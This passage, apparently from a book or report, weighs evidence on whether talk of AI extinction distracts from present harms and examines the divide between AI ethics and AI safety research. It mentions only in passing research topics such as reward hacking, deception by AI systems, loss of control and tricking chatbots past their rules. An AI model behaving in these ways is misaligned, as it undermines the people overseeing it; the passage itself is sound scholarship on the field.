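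## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political will away from the harms AI is already doing. It became a common response to the open letters of 2023. A *Nature* editorial that June, to which *Big bang, low bar* replies, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) repeats the argument in response to newer warnings, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Most people on either side have argued without data, but some now exist, mainly from the United States.

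### The argument in steps

1. The public, newspapers, donors and lawmakers have limited attention, money and time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some of it.
3. Without that talk, present harms would have received what it used.
4. So present harms get less than they otherwise would.

The first two steps are hard to deny, and the dispute is mostly about the third. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read about football rather than about present harms. Talk of extinction could also make people more interested in AI generally, which might bring more attention to present harms.

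Calling the result a distraction also requires judging that present harms deserve the attention more. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone could accept all four steps and welcome the result. Data on grants or news stories can't settle this disagreement, because they can only show whether attention moved.

The argument could be true of donors and false of the public, so each version needs its own test.

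| Audience | Evidence for distraction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction | Their worry stays the same or rises |
| The press | Stories about present harms become rarer as stories about extinction multiply | Both become more common, or extinction replaces unrelated news |
| Funders | Donors move money from work on present harms to work on extinction | Different donors pay for each, or both kinds of grant grow |
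| Lawmakers | Bills on present harms stall while legislators work on extinction | Legislators keep passing them, or drop them for other reasons |

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out differently. In their version, the first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if these effects occur, present harms get less attention. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

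Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms. They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives already dominated policy debates in other industries. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might do little about the dangers that worry people who fear extinction.

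Some of their evidence is thin. To show that companies care about immediate harms, they point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. But a company can apologise for one failure and still prefer to discuss the distant future. They also offer a plausible alternative cause for the investment boom, but this does not show that talk of extinction contributed nothing.

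Swoboda and colleagues also disagree with some critics about what companies stand to gain. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch accuses executives of deliberately shifting attention to potential threats, and remarks that even the nuclear industry always played its dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies also tended to play down risks, but they find limited evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They add that doing so deliberately would be risky for a company, because it would probably alarm the public and lawmakers and lead to more regulation now.

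### What people worry about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

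One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

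Participants then rated how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the harm was to happen within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the effect of reading about extinction, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

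| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability, existential harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

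The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated the impact of both about equally.

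One result does give some evidence of distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third study did not replicate this drop and found a slightly positive effect. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than a fifth of a point is unlikely. However, half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so a difference between the countries could explain part of the discrepancy.

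The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, while people who follow the news may read about extinction for months. Participants also did not have to choose between harms. They could give every harm a ten, but a person deciding which campaign to join, or which problem to raise with a politician, has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they face trade-offs that the survey participants did not.

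Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to influence public debate, report that messages about extinction had not led to lasting public engagement. Concern rose when messages dealt with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

The distraction argument is probably false for the public, at least when people are only briefly exposed to talk of extinction. Defending it would require evidence of a slower effect, such as results from a survey that follows the same people for a year or two and records what they read.

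### What newspapers print

Newspapers choose between stories every day, which makes them a better test of competition. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort those effects by type. An article could count under more than one type.

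| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. About 300 articles covered the environment, compared with nearly 1,200 on existential risk. Coverage of existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent.

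GPT-4o's sorting was rough. When the researchers checked it against 1,060 effects they had labelled themselves, about 15 per cent were in a plainly wrong category. They also had to leave out most paywalled articles. Errors of this size could move existential risk up or down by a few points, but it would still be far behind jobs and political deception.

Right-wing outlets gave existential risk somewhat more space than left-wing ones, 9.1 per cent of articles compared with 6.8. They differed more in what they treated as other harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that discrimination and toxic content featured in 36 per cent of articles about AI's harms in right-wing American outlets, compared with 25 per cent in left-wing ones. But the right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini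 had drawn America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A high count for discrimination therefore does not mean that the press was covering the harms AI ethics researchers had in mind.

A small share of coverage for extinction is also not enough to refute the distraction argument. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one year, 60 of them about present harms. The next year it prints 200, of which 90 are about present harms and 30 about extinction. Present harms have fallen from 60 to 45 per cent of the coverage, but the number of stories about them has risen by half. A critic could cite the fall in share, and an opponent the rise in number. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stories about present harms the newspaper would have printed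 without the talk of extinction, which a count of published articles cannot show.

Totals also don't show how prominent stories were or when they ran. The 27-country count covers almost three years, so it could miss a few weeks in May 2023 when extinction crowded out other AI stories. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that foregrounds extinction claims. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found instead that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Both can be right, because a few dramatic front pages can leave a stronger impression than hundreds of sober reports on the inside pages.

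On this evidence, talk of extinction did not push present harms out of the news up to October 2024, though it may have done so briefly. The counts end before September 2026, when the debate reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Repeating the count for that month would be a much harder test of this conclusion.

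### Who pays for what

Much more money goes to AI safety than to AI ethics. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its public grants in the area came to about $400 million in 2025, twice what it had given by December 2021, although the total may include some work on other catastrophes.

The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced it in October as a five-year, $500 million programme by ten foundations, averaging $100 million a year. According to the MacArthur Foundation, another member, the priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security (including automated decisions about credit). The foundations will give some of the money through their existing programmes, so it is unclear how much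 they would have spent on AI anyway.

One safety funder thus spent about four times the whole coalition's yearly average. That looks like neglect to people who study biased welfare systems, and it may be, but the gap does not show that money moved from one field to the other. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and if it stopped funding AI safety, it might well spend more on another of them, such as global health, and nothing on algorithmic bias. The distraction argument holds only if a donor was ready to fund work on present harms and funded work on extinction risk instead.

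Grants to two of the best-known AI ethics organisations increased. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Ford also raised its yearly support for Gebru's DAIR from about $333,000 to $550,000. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so Ford may have made these decisions before that spring. However, Humanity AI's first grants, in 2026, included $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, according to Causeartist (2026).

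Donors do not seem to have abandoned one cause for the other, so this version of the argument lacks support too. The argument is more plausible for people than for money. A computer science student can write only one doctoral thesis, and well-funded fellowships in AI safety may attract some who would otherwise have studied discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article about how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Nobody has measured how many of those students would have worked on present harms instead, though researchers could easily survey fellowship applicants to find out.

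### What lawmakers do

American states have passed many AI laws since 2023, and most concern harms that have already happened. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. The think tank AEI sorted more than 1,000 state bills and found that child safety and biometrics, including deepfakes, were among the five most common subjects.

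In 2026 the main subject of state AI bills was chatbots, particularly companion chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states and at least a dozen that became law, far more than in any other category. Both parties supported them. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that such laws passed in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control.

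States have also begun to legislate on catastrophic risk. In 2025, California and New York passed the first laws requiring developers to be open about it, according to the IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed with a bill that adds compulsory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed this bill after opposing similar efforts, which is some evidence against the view that companies talk about catastrophe only to avoid regulation. The number of laws on present harms was still growing when these few measures appeared.

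Counting laws is a crude way to measure how lawmakers spend their time, because a single bill on advanced AI can take more of a committee's time than ten bills on deepfakes. Hearings provide a closer look. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach agrees with the critics that senators neglected present harms, such as scams against older people and pollution in Black communities, but gives different reasons. Witnesses, many of them from technology companies, promised enormous benefits, described AI as unstoppable and warned against losing America's lead to China, and senators repeated all three ideas.

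People who feared extinction also promoted AI's benefits. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, told the senators that AI as capable as people could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. But fear of extinction did not lead the senators to restrain companies either. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The promised benefits outweighed both kinds of harm in the discussion. Leach did not time how long the hearings spent on each subject, so the two kinds of harm may also have competed with each other for the senators' attention to some extent.

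Federal policy offers similar evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards deregulation in Washington while the states passed a record number of AI bills. President Biden's 2023 order had covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order, which was a loss both for people focused on present harms and for those focused on extinction.

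Some present harms do get little attention in law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly American, by the risks they cover. Environmental damage and the concentration of power, both long-standing concerns of AI ethics researchers, were among the least covered. This is consistent with a complaint by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas neglect documented harms. Yet the best-covered subjects were security flaws, weak governance, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. These are more likely than extinction to have crowded out environmental damage in these documents, if anything did.

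For American legislation, then, the distraction argument is mostly wrong. It is stronger for international meetings and the government bodies that grew out of them, since Britain's 2023 summit did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that global meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats. That explains the choice of agenda but doesn't show that it took no attention from present harms. Ministers who spend two days on extinction can't spend them on other problems, and discrimination by algorithms also crosses borders.

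### Whether one worry feeds another

Some people argue that concern about extinction and concern about present harms reinforce each other. On this view, a person who learns that AI might be dangerous in one way becomes more willing to believe it is dangerous in others, and a regulator set up for one purpose can take on a second. Hoes and Gilardi's first study gives this some support, because reading about extinction also raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the third study, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after the correction.

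Concern about present harms may also increase concern about extinction. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's warning with Hinton's in May 2023, when data centres were not yet a political issue and there was no public backlash for a warning about AI to build on. By September 2026 many Americans were angry about data centres, and Coxon's message spread much further. This is a journalist's explanation of a single event, and AI had also become far more capable by then. The growth in grants and laws is equally hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's success could have increased interest in every kind of AI risk without concern about one increasing concern about another.

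The distraction argument can also be made against work on present harms. If extinction matters as much as Bostrom's arithmetic implies, the effort spent on biased software might have saved far more people if it had gone to preventing extinction. Someone who feared extinction could point out that it appeared in only 7 per cent of news articles about AI's harms, and that states have passed many more laws on deepfakes and chatbots than on extinction. But this argument has the same gap at the third step, because a legislator who gave up a bill on fake nude pictures would not necessarily write one on superintelligence.

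The clearest example of present concerns weighing against action on catastrophe comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues cite his actions to show that politicians had not forgotten present harms. One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. He also feared that it would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, so concern about other risks may not have been the deciding reason.

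## How far apart the two research communities are

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom write papers together or discuss each other's field. Since 2025, three teams have sorted thousands of papers, and all three found the fields largely separate, though they drew the line between them differently. It is also hard to tell from paper counts whether researchers avoid one another or simply work on different things.

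### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442. About 90% of these used terms from only one list, and the other 609 used terms from both.

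They then linked every two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same field:

homophily = links within a field ÷ all links

Of the links between researchers, 83.1 per cent stayed within a field. The published figures imply that for every link between safety and ethics researchers, there were about 2.8 among safety researchers and 2.1 among ethics researchers.

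Some of the 83.1 per cent of links that join researchers in the same field would occur by chance. Safety researchers account for about 55 per cent of the ends of these links and ethics researchers for 45 per cent, so if people chose partners without regard to field, about 51 per cent of links (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two kinds of random network. In one, they shuffled the field labels among the researchers and kept the links unchanged. In the other, they rewired the links at random but kept each researcher's number of links the same. A same-field share as high as 83.1 per cent almost never appeared in either.

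This test is easier to pass than it looks because the same papers determine both the links between authors and each author's field. If four people write two safety papers together, all four are classified as safety researchers, and all six links between them fall within the field. Shuffling the labels removes this dependence, so the random networks would have lower homophily even if nobody avoided the other field. Roytburg and Miller did not repeat the calculation for two specialties that are not in dispute, which would be a more informative comparison.

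Their data also show that 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network had used both kinds of terms. A single paper mentioning both interpretability and privacy is enough to put someone in this group, so the figure does not show that half the researchers work in both fields, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

The study's other headline figure is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are for authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher and counted how many chains passed through the best-connected people.

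| | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains passing through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains passing through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the labels were shuffled, the top 5 per cent still carried 86.4 per cent of the chains. A few prolific people carry most of the chains between any two groups in this network, and the division between ethics and safety adds less than two percentage points to their share.

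The share of pairs that a short chain can connect is better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. They connected a slightly smaller share of pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0 per cent, so ethics researchers seem to be poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

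### How often authors discuss the other field

Researchers can read and argue with each other's work without writing papers together. To look for this kind of exchange, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The study rated each paper on engagement, meaning how directly it addresses the tensions between the fields, and on integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both. High or low ratings on the two scales give four categories.

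| Category | Engagement | Integration | What the authors do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Mainly try to discredit the other side | 26 | 6 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Set out the disagreements and look for shared work | 21 | 38 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Put both fields' concerns side by side without asking how they conflict | 24 | 48 |
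| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leave the tensions alone | All others | All others |

Of the ethics and safety papers, 95.4 per cent do not engage with the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention it. When ethics researchers do refer to safety, they attack it in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent in the other direction. One such paper argues that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

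A language model rated the papers, using the full text of nearly all of them. As a check, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, including every paper the model had first put in one of the three rare categories and 100 it had rated as disengaged. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement.

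The number of bridging papers is also sensitive to small errors. About 3,370 papers were classified as disengaged. If 2 per cent of them were in fact bridging papers, the model missed about 67, more than the 59 it found. A check of 100 papers is too small to rule that out.

How Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the papers matters even more. They counted as ethics every paper published since 2018 at two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Safety has no comparable peer-reviewed conference, so for that field they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. A paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules therefore counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT. The selection also leaves out blog posts, most law and philosophy journals, and self-described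 "sociotechnical AI safety" work. That work brings social science into safety research and is one of the most likely places to find bridging between the two communities.

Many of the disengaged papers were also on topics that gave researchers little reason to engage. About a fifth deal with robustness, such as keeping a program accurate when someone tampers with its input. Researchers can improve an image classifier in this way without taking a position on extinction or discrimination. None of the 59 bridging papers was about robustness.

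### Problems in common

The fields overlap most directly on how to learn what people value and make a system follow it. Reward modelling, which trains a system on a learned measure of people's preferences, appears in 25 per cent of the bridging papers and 38 per cent of the confrontational ones, but in only 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. Bridging authors use such techniques to ask whose values a system should follow, while confrontational authors doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. Both are dealing with a version of the mistaken objective that made the hospital algorithm favour costly patients over sick ones.

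Researchers in both fields also distrust the tests that developers rely on. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains "not". Both groups want to understand how models reach their outputs, though for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want to monitor what the model is doing internally.

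The two fields have the strongest practical reason to cooperate where one field's remedy causes the other's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods to reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a program both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that tests only for its own kind of harm will miss such conflicts. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

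### What counts as safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva with Serena Oduro, 2026) examines where research on race falls when safety is defined as leading AI developers define it. The developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, safety research by this definition grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers, overtaking ethics research, which made up 6.0 per cent in 2025.

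Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva found 254 papers in which race was a substantial or central topic. More than half of these appeared at three ethics conferences that account for 2.5 per cent of the collection, and only three of the 254 described racial harm in safety terms.

Silva acknowledges that part of this separation follows from the sorting rules, which assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. The vocabulary count doesn't depend on those rules. It includes studies showing that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, and even those studies described the harm as a matter of ethics.

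Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". The argument draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. The data fit this reading, but they also fit the simpler explanation that safety papers seldom mention people of any kind. Only 246 of them, or 11 per cent, refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. If those 246 had named Black communities as often as ethics papers about such harm did, about six would have done so. None did, which is notable, though the sorting rules could account for a gap of that size. Catastrophe is also rare in these papers, as only 28 deal with control of AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

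How far apart the two communities appear depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. On that view, Gender Shades and the audit of the hospital algorithm were safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this view is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

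Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had already argued for a broad field in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the review that supplied 383 of the safety papers. They sort those papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group covers programs that fail on noisy or unusual data, and the few papers on existential risk are in the smallest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

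The review shows that the word "safety" covers a great deal of ordinary engineering. It is weaker evidence about the people who fear extinction from AI, because the search ended in November 2023, relied mainly on peer-reviewed research and left out the online forums where they publish much of their work. The search terms also included words such as "robust", which brought in papers by engineers who may never have considered themselves part of an AI safety community.

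The choice of definition also changes the other results. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, and only 27 per cent met the narrower definition. Nearly a third were about making programs reliable, and about as many were general machine learning. The 83.1 per cent figure therefore describes the distance between AI ethics and a large body of technical work, much of which has little to do with extinction.

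### The community behind the safety papers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community" among people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. This community formed around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. The paper examines four areas where it recruits members and develops ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

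An imaginary computer science student illustrates the gap between the two communities. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company building language models and spends evenings reading research on the AI safety community's forums. Someone could follow this path for years without attending an ethics conference, even if they had nothing against the people who do. Money helped to widen the gap. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the safety community's projects, until his exchange went bankrupt that November.

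Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community outside universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that the community's moral convictions and factual claims have fused, and that both now influence companies and governments. They deliberately exclude AI ethics from their study, so it cannot show whether that community is more open. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied the AI ethics community in the same way.

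### How other AI researchers rank the dangers

Most people who build or study AI belong to neither community. In the largest survey of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86 per cent for the spread of false information, 73 per cent each for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people and for dangerous groups using it to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 per cent for worsening inequality.

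Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents' concerns didn't divide neatly between the two fields, since they worried about both inequality, a typical ethics topic, and engineered viruses, a typical safety topic. However, the survey dates from late 2023, and only about 15 per cent of the people invited replied, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

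### Hostility or specialisation

Very little of the separation between the two communities' published papers looks like hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 32 confrontational papers, less than 1 per cent of the total, 26 of them from the ethics side. Scientists in neighbouring specialties often ignore each other because they have different training, methods and conferences. In 2023, Bender called talk of a "schism" between the fields ahistorical. A schism divides a group that was once united, but these fields had different origins. AI ethics grew largely out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology, while AI safety grew largely out of rationalism, effective altruism and work on control problems.

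Outside the journals, the tone is harsher. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) collects examples from both sides. Some safety advocates had dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as dumb or as arguments about status, while some ethics researchers had called fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion. The essay omits some references and the names of people who advised on it because the subject was so sensitive, which suggests that people expected to be harmed by being seen to mediate.

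Some of the friction came from differences in manners. The essay reports that safety researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. Such questions may be normal in the safety community, but the people they asked felt interrogated and became distrustful.

Specialisation probably explains most of the distance between the two communities, and hostility is concentrated among a smaller number of people who argue in public. These people may have disproportionate influence, because newcomers are likely to encounter the quarrel before the research. But specialisation can cause harm even without hostility. For example, a safety team could release a toxicity filter that silences Black users because it missed studies of the problem presented at a conference it doesn't follow.

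### Proposals for working together

Attempts to connect the two fields began before the public quarrel. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake because the concerns are connected. For example, the rules and institutions that governments create for today's systems will affect how they handle more powerful ones. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis later added another connection. These connections give each side a reason to follow the other's work, but they don't help a funder who must choose between the two.

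Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they split the distinction into four dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A wrongful arrest after a facial recognition search involves an existing system and a well-documented harm. A pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help might also involve an existing system, but it is uncertain and extreme, so calling it a "long-term" concern is misleading.

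*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is as arguably the main difference between the two communities. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if development continues, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Better terms make this disagreement easier to locate but cannot settle it, although evidence about what AI systems do might.

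In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested working around the disagreement through an "incompletely theorized agreement". They borrowed the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree on a decision without sharing the reasons for it. The Future of Life Institute and its critics had an agreement of this kind in 2023, when both called for labels on AI-generated media.

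This is the most practical of the three proposals because it requires the least of participants. It fails when the two sides' reasons lead to opposite policies. For example, people worried about misuse have a reason to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. But those worried about concentrated power have a reason to protect these models, because otherwise a few companies decide who may use the technology and at what price. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list this dispute among five opportunities for joint research, but they accept that some disagreements reflect different values and should remain, and that a compromise could weaken useful rules.

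More recent proposals focus on institutions. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions, reviewers from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference published their study, exists partly to encourage this kind of collaboration, but Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

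## Which harms government AI safety bodies took on

Researchers disagree about which harms count as safety issues, and governments had to decide this when they set up bodies to deal with AI. Their decisions changed several times between 2022 and 2026.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a set of principles that grew out of research on present harms. One of the officials behind it, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, had co-written *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 critique of judging algorithms in isolation. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, list five protections:

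- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over how others use their data.
- People should know when a system is in use and how it affected the result.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix a mistake.

The office spent a year consulting hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives. Nelson and colleagues wrote that the Blueprint was for people such as fathers whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches, a student whom video software falsely accused of cheating, and older Americans who lost health benefits when an algorithm changed.

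The first protection in OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) uses "safe" about systems that people already depend on. The Blueprint mentions software for patient care that had proved "unsafe, ineffective, or biased". Its principles apply to automated systems in general, so they would cover even a formula as simple as Robodebt's. The last two principles, on notice and explanation and on human alternatives, would have helped the Dutch parents who could not find out why their payments had stopped.

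But the Blueprint had no legal force, as Digital Watch's *US White House publishes Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* points out. Some of it became binding on federal agencies in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget ordered them to check for discrimination in AI that affected people's rights.

### The Bletchley summit

By then the British government had taken a different approach. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

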